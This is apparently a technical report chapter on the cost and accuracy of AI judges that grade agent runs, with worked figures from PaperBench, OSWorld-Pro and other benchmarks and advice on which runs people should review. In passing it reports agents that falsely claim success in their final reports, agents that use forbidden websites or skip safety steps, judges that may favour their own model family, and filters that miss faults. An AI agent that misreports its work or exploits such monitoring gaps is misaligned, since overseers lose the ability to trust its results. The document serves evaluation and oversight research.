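Starace and colleagues report that their judge uses about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens to grade one PaperBench submission. The average paper has 416 criteria, so the judge uses about 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens per criterion. These per-criterion figures are approximate because the token counts may come from the few papers the team used to test its judges rather than from all twenty.

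The judge was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, which cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The bill at those prices is

50 × 1.10 + 2 × 4.40 = $63.80

which is close to the $66 that the team gives. A footnote in the paper attributes the figure to the price of o1, a much more expensive model, but this seems to be a slip. At o1's $15 and $60, the same tokens would have cost $870, near the $830 that the team reports for o1 as the judge.

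The input is so large because the judge grades each criterion in a separate call. Each call contains the full text of the paper, the addendum, the relevant files from the submission, the reproduction script, its log if the criterion needs it, some of the preceding criteria, and the criterion itself. If the submission is too big for the context window, the judge first ranks the files by relevance in an extra call, using the paper and a list of file names. The grading call then includes up to ten of them.

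If the paper and its addendum take 25,000 tokens, 416 grading calls read 10.4 million tokens of the same text, about a fifth of the 50 million total. The ranking calls could double that repeated text. The prompt already suits caching because the paper is near the front and the criterion is at the end. If the submission is small enough for the judge to load every file, the files repeat too, and most of the 50 million tokens could qualify for the caching discount, but only the paper and the addendum qualify if the judge picks different files for each criterion.

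The price per criterion also varies with the evidence. In PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version of the benchmark by Starace and colleagues, the judge grades only the code-development criteria and nobody runs the code. These make up 44% of all criteria, but grading them costs about $10 per submission, or 15% of the full price. If the averages are comparable, a code criterion costs about 5 cents and each of the others about 24 cents. The difference is probably due to the length of the logs and result files, so to save money, a team could start by shortening the logs that the judge reads.

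Merging criteria can also cut the cost. In an experiment on one submission, Starace and colleagues collapsed everything below the third level of the rubric tree, so that the judge gave a whole branch a single score between 0 and 1. The cost fell to a tenth, and the final score stayed close to the one from the full rubric. They call the result preliminary and also saw cases where the merged grading worked badly.

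If each model reasoned as much as o3-mini did, the original 50 million input and 2 million output tokens would cost $6 on GPT-6 Luna, $120 on GPT-6 Sol and $600 on GPT-6 Astra at today's prices.

### Judges that read less of the run

A judge doesn't always need the whole record. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that falsely claim in their final report to have finished a task. They gave two judge models the report alone, with the last 30% of the run, or with the full run. The judges did about as well with the last 30% as with the full run, but the stronger judge did clearly worse with the report alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that the earlier steps mostly add noise, such as tool errors and abandoned drafts.

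On the 200-step run, reading only the last 30% would cut the input from 0.4 million to 0.12 million tokens. But the agents in this experiment were small models with simple tasks, such as answering a question from one file, so the result may not hold for runs of several hundred steps. A judge that reads only the end of a run can look for a false claim of success there, but it will miss a required check that the agent skipped near the beginning.

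### Judges that use tools

A more flexible way to read less is to let the judge decide what to open. This judge is an agent that gets the rubric and access to the run and final files, searches for the parts relevant to a criterion, opens them, perhaps runs a test, and gives its verdict. PaperBench's judge can choose files but can't search inside them or run anything.

Few papers report what a tool-using judge costs per run, so a planner has to estimate it from the judge's own steps. The judge pays only for what it opens, but it rereads its own history each time it acts. Suppose it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and rubric, takes 30 steps, and adds 3,000 tokens to its history at each step. Its input comes to

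30 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 29) = 1.9 million tokens

or $3.81 on GPT-6 Sol. That is nearly five times the cost of one plain reading of the 200-step run. With caching the input costs about $0.60, slightly less than the plain reading.

The comparison depends on how many steps the judge takes. At 60 steps, the cost with caching nearly triples, and nobody knows in advance how many steps the judge will need for a given run. A team should therefore cap the judge's steps and budget for the cap rather than the average. It should also have the judge assess many criteria in one session, because a fresh 30-step session for each of 416 criteria would cost about $240 per submission, even with caching.

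If the judge reruns the agent's code, the team also pays for computing time. Each PaperBench reproduction script can run for up to 12 hours on a machine with a graphics processor. The scripts that agents wrote in 2025 did little and finished in 5.5 minutes on average, so rerunning all 646 submissions took about 59 hours of machine time. If every script ran for the full 12 hours, the total would be about 130 times as long.

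Rerunning the code for each criterion would multiply that time by several hundred. PaperBench runs the script once and uses the same log and output files for every criterion. A judge with tools can also start from the saved results and run code again only when they leave a question open.

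## Choosing a judge: what more accuracy costs

Cheaper judges usually make more mistakes, so lowering j may lead to more wrong verdicts. A cost–accuracy curve helps a planner weigh this tradeoff. To draw one, the team has people carefully label a set of runs, then gives the same runs to every candidate judge. It plots each judge by its cost per run and its agreement with the human labels, then removes any judge that another judge equals or beats on both. Among the remaining judges, a more accurate one always costs more, so the team only has to decide how much to spend.

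### Testing judges on the same labels

The reference labels have to test the judge fairly. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which evaluates agents that work with tools and images, three experts each labelled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent setups, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each expert received exactly what the judge received, including the judge's instructions and the list of changes the agent had made to a database. If the experts had seen more, the judge's apparent errors could have come from missing information rather than poor judgement.

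The labels shouldn't come from a candidate judge either, because a model tends to agree with itself. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges, two of which had helped produce the reference labels. It used a subset of labels that people had decided as an independent check.

Deliberately damaging good runs is a cheaper way to get labels, and Mohammadi's customer-support study used it. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts from a correct run, then pads it with useless steps, cuts it off halfway, corrupts an argument or inserts a call to a tool that doesn't exist. A good judge should prefer the original. Nobody has to read the runs to label them, but the method only tests for faults that someone thought to plant.

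Plain accuracy is a poor measure of agreement when one answer is rare. Most of these tests use F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (R, the share of true positives that the judge finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each possible answer. In OSWorld-Pro, only 10.6% of steps complete a subgoal, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 89.4% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.94 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

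*ProfBench* (2025), which tests judges on written answers to professional questions, includes judges that a team can rule out because a cheaper one scored at least as well. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 76.3 out of 100 and cost $11.31 for the whole test. GPT-4.1-mini reached 76.4 for $2.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached the same score for $0.62. A team that chose GPT-4.1 by reputation would have paid eighteen times as much as with Flash-Lite without getting a better score. GPT-4.1-nano stays on the cost-accuracy curve because it costs only $0.56, but few teams would give up 8.5 points to save six cents.

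Once a judge agrees with experts about as closely as they agree with each other, their labels can't show that a costlier judge is better. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judges graded the same answers to 101 professional tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.813, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at 0.801 and 0.802. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

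With few labelled runs, it is hard to tell which judge is more accurate. *ParaAgent* (2026) tested two open models as judges on 100 runs that people had labelled. Both scored 89% on answer quality, but on faithfulness the smaller model scored 76% and the larger 83%. How easily chance could produce that seven-run gap depends on how many runs only one judge got right. If there were seven such runs and the larger model was right on all of them, chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 64 tries. If there were 27 and the larger model was right on 17, chance would do so about once in four tries. A team should therefore keep each judge's verdict on each run, because the number of runs that only one judge got right can't be worked out from the two percentages.

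A judge's score on someone else's labeled runs is a weak guide to how accurate it will be on yours. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) compared judges that look for security problems in agent runs, using 5,219 runs from several datasets. JEV had the best average score, but its F1 was 93.8 on one dataset and 61.1 on another, and GLM-5.2, which ranked second on average, beat it on a third dataset. The paper also scores each judge only on the runs where it returned a valid answer. That is reasonable if failures are rare, but a judge that often fails on the longest runs would look better than it is, so a planner should count a missing verdict as a wrong one.

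### PaperBench's judges in 2025

Starace and colleagues tested five models against the same human grades of five partial replications, four of papers in the benchmark and one of a paper from its development set. The table gives each model's F1 for all criteria and for each of the three types, with the cost of grading one submission.

| Judge | Cost | F1, all criteria | Code development | Execution | Result match |
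|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

A judge that guessed at random scored an F1 of 0.49. Both o1-mini and GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and were less accurate, which leaves GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o1 to compare. Moving from GPT-4o-mini to o3-mini raised F1 by 0.24 and cost $58 more. Moving on to o1 raised it by 0.01 and cost another $764, and with only five submissions a difference that small could easily be noise. The team chose o3-mini.

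The judge's overall F1 somewhat overstates its accuracy on the agents of that time, because they earned nearly all their points on code development, where its F1 was lowest, at 0.72. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on code-development criteria, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on matching results. The judge's F1 of 0.94 on result criteria is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of that agent's score.

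Newer models have replaced all five in the table. A team that wants a current judge for PaperBench can test new models on the same five submissions. If they used as many tokens as o3-mini did, this would cost about $30 with GPT-6 Luna, $600 with GPT-6 Sol and $3,000 with GPT-6 Astra, before any caching. Even the most expensive of these tests costs less than having experts grade the five submissions again, which would cost $6,000 at the 12 hours per submission that Starace and colleagues assume.

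### OSWorld-Pro's judges in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested 18 judges, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 at six levels of reasoning effort each, against human labels for every step. The step score is the average macro-F1 over the four labels. The table lists some of the 18 judges, with the cost of judging all 305 runs.

| Judge | Effort | Cost, 305 runs | Step score | Subgoal score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
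| Luna | None | $9.53 | 71.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| Luna | Maximum | $15.45 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Terra | None | $95.36 | 77.2 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Terra | Extra high | $114.51 | 79.3 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Terra | Maximum | $155.04 | 80.9 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| Sol | Extra high | $219.51 | 82.0 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Sol | Maximum | $249.60 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Second human reader | – | – | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |

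Eight of the 18 judges are off the cost-accuracy curve for the step score. Sol at maximum effort, which the team used to grade the agents, is one of them because the extra-high setting scored the same for $30 less. Sol at medium effort or below is also off the curve because a smaller model that reasons more scores higher for less money. Gaps of half a point mean little here because scores moved by up to 0.6% when the team reran a judge.

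Each further point of step score costs more. Over the 305 runs, a point costs about $27 between Luna and Terra at maximum effort, and about $59 between Terra at maximum effort and Sol at extra-high effort. Reaching the level of a human reader takes another 13 points. At roughly 8 hours per run, one reader needs about 2,440 hours, which comes to $48,800 even at a hypothetical $20 an hour, or about $3,600 per point.

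The choice between Luna and Sol depends mostly on the number of runs. For 305 runs, Sol costs $204 more, about the price of ten reviewer hours at that wage, so a team may as well buy the better judge. For 100,000 runs, Luna at maximum effort would cost about $5,000 and Sol at extra-high effort about $72,000.

### What the average hides

The same judge scores 82.0 on steps and 93.0 on tasks, mostly because the scores are defined differently. The subgoal score is the share of subgoals whose final status, complete or not, the judge gets right. A subgoal counts as complete if the judge marks it complete at any step. The task score is 100 minus the average difference between the percentage of a run's subgoals that the judge marks complete and the percentage that people mark complete.

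Several kinds of error therefore disappear when step labels are combined into subgoal results and then into a percentage for the task. If the judge marks a subgoal complete one step late, it gets two step labels wrong but the subgoal right. If it wrongly passes one of nine subgoals and wrongly fails another, it gets only 78% of the subgoals right, but its percentage for the task is still exactly right. Even a judge that ignores the run can get a fairly high task score. If the true percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a judge that answered 50 every time would score 75. The task score is a fair guide to how far agents get on average, but it isn't evidence that the judge can find the step where a run went wrong.

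Even a score of 94.1 on subgoals can leave many whole runs misjudged. Wang and colleagues rank agents by the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal, so a single wrong "not complete" turns a successful run into a fail. If errors were independent across subgoals, the judge would get all nine subgoals of a typical run right only 58% of the time, and a second human reader would do so 67% of the time. The true figures are probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the same difficult runs.

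The step score is itself an average over four labels of very different quality.

| Judge | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human reader | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| Sol, maximum effort | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| Terra, maximum effort | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 |
| Luna, maximum effort | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |
| Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |

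The best-reasoning judges are about 30 points behind people on feasibility. People marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at an infeasible subgoal, while Sol at maximum effort marked only 5.1%, so it found at most a third of the cases. More reasoning made this worse, since Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning. The progress scores are slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues score progress only on steps where the judge got feasibility right.

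The right judge therefore depends on which label a team needs. A team that only needs to know which subgoals an agent completed can use Luna, which scores 93.3 to Sol's 94.3 and costs a sixteenth as much. None of the 18 judges is reliable for assessing whether an agent gives up sensibly on impossible tasks. When Wang and colleagues ranked agents, they avoided this problem by using human labels for whether each subgoal was feasible.

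### Coarser criteria

Merging the lower levels of PaperBench's rubric tree cut the cost of grading to a tenth, the largest saving of this kind. The judge makes far fewer decisions, but each one is harder because it covers many requirements at once.

The evidence is one submission for one paper, which the judge graded three times at each depth. With the tree cut at the third level or deeper, the judge's total was close to its total with the full rubric of 361 criteria. This compares the judge only with itself. A single total can also match by luck, because differences in separate branches can cancel, as errors do in OSWorld-Pro's task score.

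A better test would compare the judge's score for each branch with a human score, and it would need no new labelling. The five human-graded submissions have a grade for every criterion, and the rubric's weighted averages turn these into branch scores. A team could run this test before trusting the cheaper version. Even if the judge passes, a branch score of 0.6 doesn't show which requirement failed, and a reviewer can't check it as easily as a yes or no.

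### Grading only part of the work

PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code, saves about 85% of the grading cost. Starace and colleagues compared o1's scores on the two versions and found a correlation of 0.48. Squaring this gives 0.23, so the code score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. They also fitted a line:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

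The line predicts a score of 24.5% on the full benchmark from o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, and o1 scored 24.4%. But a fitted line has to be about right at the average. It can be far off for a single paper, because an agent may write plausible code that fails when run.

The lighter version also keeps the criteria on which the o3-mini judge was least reliable and drops those on which it did best. The lighter version may still be good enough for quickly comparing two versions of the same agent, which is roughly the use Starace and colleagues describe. A team that plans to rely on it should first grade a few dozen of its own agents' submissions with both the lighter and full versions, since the correlation is based on a single 2024 model.

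### Less reasoning, or reasoning only where it helps

In OSWorld-Pro, turning off Sol's reasoning cut the bill by only 24%, while its step score fell by seven points and its macro-F1 on completion fell from 94.3 to 67.8. Switching to a smaller model at high effort was better value, and Terra at maximum effort beat Sol at medium effort for 22% less. More reasoning didn't always help, since Luna and Terra did slightly worse with low effort than with none. Wang and colleagues suspect that a small reasoning allowance cuts the model's thinking short.

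Reviewers can also pay for reasoning only on the items that need it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3 family as judges, with reasoning on and off, on three standard tests in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes did harm, because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

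The team then trained a router, a small neural network that switches reasoning on or off based on a numerical summary of the question and both answers. Training maximises the share of right verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget. In effect, the budget sets a minimum gain per unit of extra cost. Suppose a plain verdict costs 1 unit and a reasoned one costs 5. If reasoning raises the chance of a right verdict from 70% to 90% on a coding item and from 90% to 91% on a factual item, it gains 5 percentage points per extra unit on the first and 0.25 on the second. With a minimum of 2 points per unit, the router uses reasoning only on the coding item.

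On items like those it had trained on, the router matched the accuracy of a judge that always reasons and cost about half as much. It also beat random switching on unfamiliar tests. The main risk on such tests is overspending, since a router tuned on cheap items may exceed its budget on costlier ones. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the most expensive items extra weight during training. In their test, this kept spending within the budget but reduced accuracy somewhat.

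The saving would probably be smaller for agent runs. In this study reasoning multiplied the tokens by 3 to 11, while in OSWorld-Pro it raised Sol's bill by only a third. Switching reasoning off for half of the runs would cut Sol's average cost of 82 cents per run by about 10 cents. Using both models could save more. If Luna judged every run at maximum effort and Sol judged a fifth of them again at extra-high effort, the average would be 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.72, or about $0.19 per run, against $0.72 for Sol alone. Wang and colleagues did not test such a mixture, and it would work only if there were a way to identify the runs that Luna gets wrong.

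### Filtering before the judge

A pre-filter is a cheap test that removes items before the judge sees them. Learned filters remove some items the judge needed to see. The safest filters are plain rules that avoid this, such as PaperBench's automatic zero for submissions without a script.

Marcovitz (2026), in *Signals and Queries*, describes a learned filter from Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. The agent in the test has 36 policies. Without the filter, a language model checks which of them apply to each customer message, which takes 36 calls and about 69,000 input tokens per message. To build the filter, a model writes ten example messages that should trigger each policy and ten near misses that should not. A simple classifier for each policy learns to tell them apart, then scores the live conversation at almost no cost. The language model checks only the policies that pass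 the filter.

The filter removes at least 30% of the policies, which would leave about 25 calls and 48,000 tokens. It keeps 91–93% of the policies that apply, depending on the supplier of the text embeddings (the numerical summaries it works from). Only about a third of the policies it keeps are relevant, so most of the remaining checks are unnecessary, but Marcovitz accepts this because a policy that the filter drops never gets checked. Likewise, a judge that checks an agent's steps against a long list of rules can't catch violations of rules that the filter drops. If the filter keeps 93% of the relevant rules and the judge catches 90% of the violations it looks for, together they catch about 84% of violations.

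The case is weaker because the reference labels came from another language model, so the 93% measures agreement with a judge and may not reflect what a person would find. With one of the two suppliers, a simple cut-off on text similarity did nearly as well without any training, with the same recall and one point less precision. The 30% saving is also small compared with the tenfold saving from a smaller model or a coarser rubric. Caching the shared text often saves more without dropping anything. Projects that train models on judges' scores can instead use small models that score individual steps, which replace most calls to a large judge.

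### Repeating the judge

Since a judge may answer differently each time, it seems natural to ask several times and take the average. This removes random error but not bias, the part of the error that comes back on every call. If a judge's score for a run is off by a fixed bias b plus random noise with standard deviation σ, then the typical error of an average over n calls is

√(b² + σ²/n)

With a bias of 4 points and noise of 6, one call has a typical error of 7.2 points. Averaging four calls reduces the error to 5.0, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 4.3 at sixteen times the cost of one call. No number of calls reduces it below the 4-point bias.

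Majority votes on yes-or-no criteria can reduce accuracy. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a criterion, a vote of three independent calls is right 90% of the time. But if the judge misreads another criterion and is right only 30% of the time, the vote is right 22% of the time.

Repeats barely changed the step score in OSWorld-Pro, so there is little random error to remove, but Sol is still 13 points behind people. A judge can give the same wrong answer every time, so a team should measure consistency and agreement separately. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) does this by running each judge three or five times on the same items. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research plans, every judge passed bad answers more often than it failed good ones, including GPT-5, which agreed best with experts at an F1 of 0.937.

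Bias does less harm in a ranking, provided it is the same for every agent. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) scored 2,070 runs with two judges from different companies. The judges used the scale differently, but their average scores for each agent setup produced almost the same ranking on one of the main measures.

Uneven bias is worse because it can reverse a close ranking. In *ProfBench*, GPT-4.1-nano was off by 14.5 points on answers from o3 but by only 0.7 on answers from Grok 4. GPT-4.1 was off by about 5 points on all three models whose answers it graded, a smaller spread than Flash-Lite's, so even a team that only wants a ranking might have a reason to pay for GPT-4.1. For long runs, the obvious risk is a judge that prefers longer records, since it would favour agents that take more steps. *BabelJudge* tests for this error, among others.

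A judge may also favour its own model family. Wang and colleagues were somewhat reassured that Sol, as judge, scored itself below four other models. This is weak evidence against bias, because an unbiased judge might have scored Sol even lower. A direct test would compare Sol's verdicts on its own runs with human verdicts on the same runs.

A team with money for a second call will usually learn more from another company's model than from repeating the first call. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared several judges on naming the step at which a run went wrong. The four main judges all named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, but at least two came within one step of each other in 56 of the 57. The judges fell into two groups, one that placed the error early and one that placed it late or found no mistake. Two judges from the same group can agree closely and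 share the same bias. Only human labels reveal a bias that all the judges share, and with enough labels a team can correct the final score for it.

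## Choosing which runs people read

Which runs people read can matter more than r, the share they read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad and people have 333 hours, enough to read 1,000 runs at 20 minutes each. If they pick runs at random, they will find about ten of the bad ones. If a reasonably good judge points them to suspicious runs, they can find about 80 in less time.

Which runs people should read depends on the purpose of the review. A team needs a representative sample of all its runs to estimate how often its agent succeeds. If it wants to find bad runs, so that it can fix the agent or throw out invalid results, it should look where bad runs are likely to be, though it may then find only the faults it expected.

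### Random picks

With random picks, every run has the same chance of selection. Readers may come across faults that nobody thought to look for, but they can easily miss rare ones. If a share p of the runs is bad, the chance that n random runs include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, a team has to read about 300 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs in a fraction p of runs, the number is about 3 / p, so a fault in 10% of runs takes about 30 readings and a fault in 0.1% takes about 3,000. Reading 300 runs takes 100 hours at 20 minutes per run, or 2,400 hours at the 8 hours per run that OSWorld-Pro's step labels took.

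Seeing a fault once is rarely enough to explain it. For a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times takes about 630 runs. Readers also overlook things, and if they miss one bad run in five, they need to read about 370 runs instead of 300 for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. A small pool needs somewhat fewer readings. If 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, reading about 260 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

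The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often false when agents attempt the same task many times. Suppose a fault appears in every run of 1% of the tasks and nowhere else. If the 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, there is a 74% chance that none of them contains the fault. Giving a reader many attempts at one task saves preparation time, but a search for rare faults should cover as many tasks as possible.

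### Stratified picks

Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups and draws a set number from each. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several partners, suggests many ways to form the groups. A team can group runs by length or score, or pick out those that hit a token limit or ran into tool errors. It can also look for tasks on which repeated attempts gave very different scores, and for successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. Rare but important types of run should make up a larger share of the sample than they do of all runs.

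Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only part of some selected runs, either the start and end or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, using up to ten models on 300 workplace tasks. A program scored each of the 20,454 runs from 0 to 1. The team used stratified sampling to select 6,864 runs and study what went wrong.

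For each pairing of a model and a harness on the 274 general tasks, they drew 80 runs, 20 with full credit and 60 without. They aimed to split the 60 evenly between runs that scored zero, runs that scored above zero but below 0.8, and runs that scored from 0.8 to just short of full credit. Within each score band, they spread the runs across task types. For the 26 tasks that involve images or other media, they drew 12 runs per pairing.

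The split of 20 full-credit runs and 60 failures per pairing is close to the overall mix. About 26% of all runs on the general tasks earned full credit, compared with 25% of the sample. The main benefit of the split is that every pairing gets enough runs of each kind. The OpenCode harness with the GLM-5.3 model earned full credit on 98 tasks, so each of those runs had about a 20% chance of selection. The Nanobot harness with Qwen3.8-27B earned it on only 47, which raised the chance to about 43%.

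Yao and colleagues recorded this chance, the inclusion probability, for every run. A run picked with a 20% chance stands for five runs, while one picked with a 43% chance stands for little more than two. Without these probabilities, nobody could use the sample to estimate results for all the runs. They warn that their raw error counts don't show how common each error is across the benchmark.

The sample also shows why a team should read some successful runs. Of the 1,400 full-credit runs, 403 contained an error. Most of these errors were probably harmless, such as a wrong tool call that the agent then corrected. But 75 of the full-credit runs had errors in saved state or output files, such as inconsistent results or duplicated changes, and a team that read only failures would have missed them.

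Yao and colleagues added 620 successful runs in which the same model did the same task with a different harness. Reading the two runs side by side can show where the failed one went wrong. In one pair, the agent had to collect application documents. It kept a declaration that was still valid under one harness, but under the other it left the declaration out, sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder, and then checked its files without noticing the omission. The faulty run's outputs were consistent with one another, so a reader who saw only that run could easily have missed the error.

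People read only a small part of the 6,864 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna classified the errors, and people reviewed every case it marked as uncertain. Two people also labelled the same 100 random runs without seeing Luna's labels. Their full sets of labels matched each other on 97% of the runs, and matched Luna's on 98% and 97%. This is strong evidence for common errors but weak evidence for rare ones. Luna found an agent stuck in repeated deliberation in only about 1% of the sampled runs, so the chance that the 100 runs included no such case is more than one in three.

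A grouping that seems sensible can also fail to separate good runs from bad. Failed runs are often longer, so a team might read the longest runs first. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness made more than 40 model requests on 85 of the 274 general tasks, and 40% of those runs scored below 0.8, compared with 48% of the shorter ones. A team should check a few dozen runs to see whether a signal predicts failure before using it to choose which runs people read.

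### Text searches and judge flags

A filter picks out suspicious runs for people to read. The simplest filter is a text search, which works well when a fault leaves an exact trace. For example, a search of PaperBench's logs for forbidden websites turned up 10 violations in 646 runs. Starace and colleagues had the program save each hit with a few surrounding lines, so that a person could judge it without opening the full run.

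If the team had read runs at random, it would have needed to read about 170 for a 95% chance of finding even one violation, and would typically have found two or three. The search cost almost nothing and covered every run. But the count of ten is a minimum, because the search would miss an agent that copied code from a site the team had not listed.

Text search works badly for behaviour that agents can express in many ways. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether agents were refusing to attempt hacking challenges. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few cases. When they read some runs, they saw clear refusals that contained none of these words.

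A judge can recognise such cases, so many teams have one read every run and send people only the runs it flags. Feng, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) to build a benchmark of agents that finish without taking a necessary safety step. For example, an agent might decrypt customer records to repair them and fail to delete the readable copy. The team ran agents built on four models on 1,000 coding and command-line tasks and got 5,684 usable runs. One person would have needed about 1,900 hours to read them all at 20 minutes each.

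GPT-5.6 Sol first discarded the runs that seemed to contain nothing relevant, then listed the missing safety steps in the rest. The team also repeated tasks until Sol found an attempt with nothing missing, to get clean runs for comparison. This produced 180 suspect runs and 180 apparently clean ones. Two software engineers, each with more than five years' experience, independently checked all 360 and agreed on the complete list of missing steps in 82.2% of them. They settled disagreements by discussion and dropped ambiguous cases, leaving 240 runs, half of them clean.

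The engineers could catch Sol's mistakes only in the 360 runs they received. Feng and colleagues report no human check of the runs Sol discarded, so the filter's recall is unknown. There is some reason for concern, because the highest recall among the 14 existing models tested on the finished benchmark was only 49% of the missing steps. Listing every missing step is harder than noticing that a run deserves a closer look, so the filter may have done much better than that.

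The gap matters less for this project than it would elsewhere because the team needed good examples rather than a count. But the benchmark can't include a fault that Sol always overlooks, so it may be easier than real runs for Sol and similar models. The gap would be more serious if a team used the same procedure to certify an agent as safe, because the discarded runs may contain the faults that team most needs to find.

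### Runs on which graders disagree

Another approach is to have two judges grade everything and regrade the items they disagree on. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *AutoResearchClaw* to compare systems that run machine-learning experiments on their own. Each of the 25 research topics had a rubric of 8 to 11 criteria, and two AI agents built on models from different companies scored every criterion from 0 to 1. If their scores differed by more than 0.20, the criterion was graded again. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

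The paper doesn't say that people did the second round. Human experts scored a separate subset under the same rules, and in the audited part the average difference on a criterion was below 0.10. Most disagreements were about partial implementations, where the code was ambiguous. These are good cases for an expert to review, because the answer is uncertain and the rubric may need clearer wording.

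A team that sends disagreements between judges to people can save time if it ranks them by the gap multiplied by the criterion's weight, which puts the most important ones first. In Liu and colleagues' example rubric, one criterion carries 20 points out of 100 and several carry 5. A gap of 0.25 between the judges changes the total by 5 points on the 20-point criterion and by 1.25 points on a 5-point one.

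Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that both judges make. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of verdicts and are both wrong on 1%. If they share half of their mistakes, they disagree on 10% and are both wrong on 5%. The second pair leaves five times as many errors hidden, even though it agrees more often and gives people less to read.

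This is another reason to choose judges from different companies. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing different models and different methods, such as a judge, a keyword search and a fixed rule, and reading the runs on which they disagree. They cite an evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, combined three such methods.

### Runs that the judge accepts

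Some teams have people read only what an AI judge approves. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) asked six automated research systems to write a paper from a summary of each of eight award-winning studies. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight papers were too short. Three AI reviewers assessed the other 37 and accepted 10. Human experts reviewed only those 10, and each paper received three human reviews.

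The experts were much harsher. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews and concluded that none of the systems reliably produced publishable papers. This is strong evidence that the automated review accepts bad papers. Reading the accepted work also makes sense when a team will use whatever the judge approves, because a wrong acceptance then does direct harm.

No expert read the 27 papers that the automated review rejected, so the study can't show how many of them were good. Reviewing them all would have taken 81 reviews on top of the 30 already done. Reviewing nine picked at random would have taken 27 reviews, and if five of the rejected papers were good, the sample would have had an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

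Reading only accepted papers also affects the comparison between people and automated judges. Gaddipati and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.29 between human and automated overall ratings. All the papers behind that figure had already passed the automated review, so their automated ratings probably varied less than those of all 37 papers, which tends to lower a correlation. The correlation might have been higher if the experts had also read some papers that the judges rated poorly.

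### Checking a filter against human labels

Dubois and colleagues describe how to check whether a filter finds what it should. They use "scanner" to mean any automatic method for finding patterns in runs, whether a text search or a judge. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives a shorter account and introduces free software that AISI built with Meridian Labs. The software can scan thousands of runs in parallel.

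The team first reads some runs and replaces a broad question, such as "Can we trust this result?", with one about something visible in a run, such as "Did the agent refuse the task?" It then writes a scanner with a definition of each category and tries it on about ten runs, then ten more. After that, it checks the scanner in four steps.

1. Run the scanner on the runs.
2. Choose a validation set. It should include successful and failed runs, cases on which the scanner was unsure, and every category that the scanner can assign. If the scanner only reports hits, the set must also include runs that it did not flag.
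3. Have people label the set without seeing the scanner's answers or knowing what result the researchers expect. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether a command failed. Questions of judgement, such as whether an answer is harmful, need several people.
4. Compare the labels with the scanner's answers, using measures such as precision, recall and F1. Read the errors, improve the definitions and check again.

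Dubois and colleagues suggest that, if the behaviour is rare, a team first run a broader scanner and then have people label its hits more precisely. To detect cheating by internet search, for instance, a team could first flag every use of the internet.

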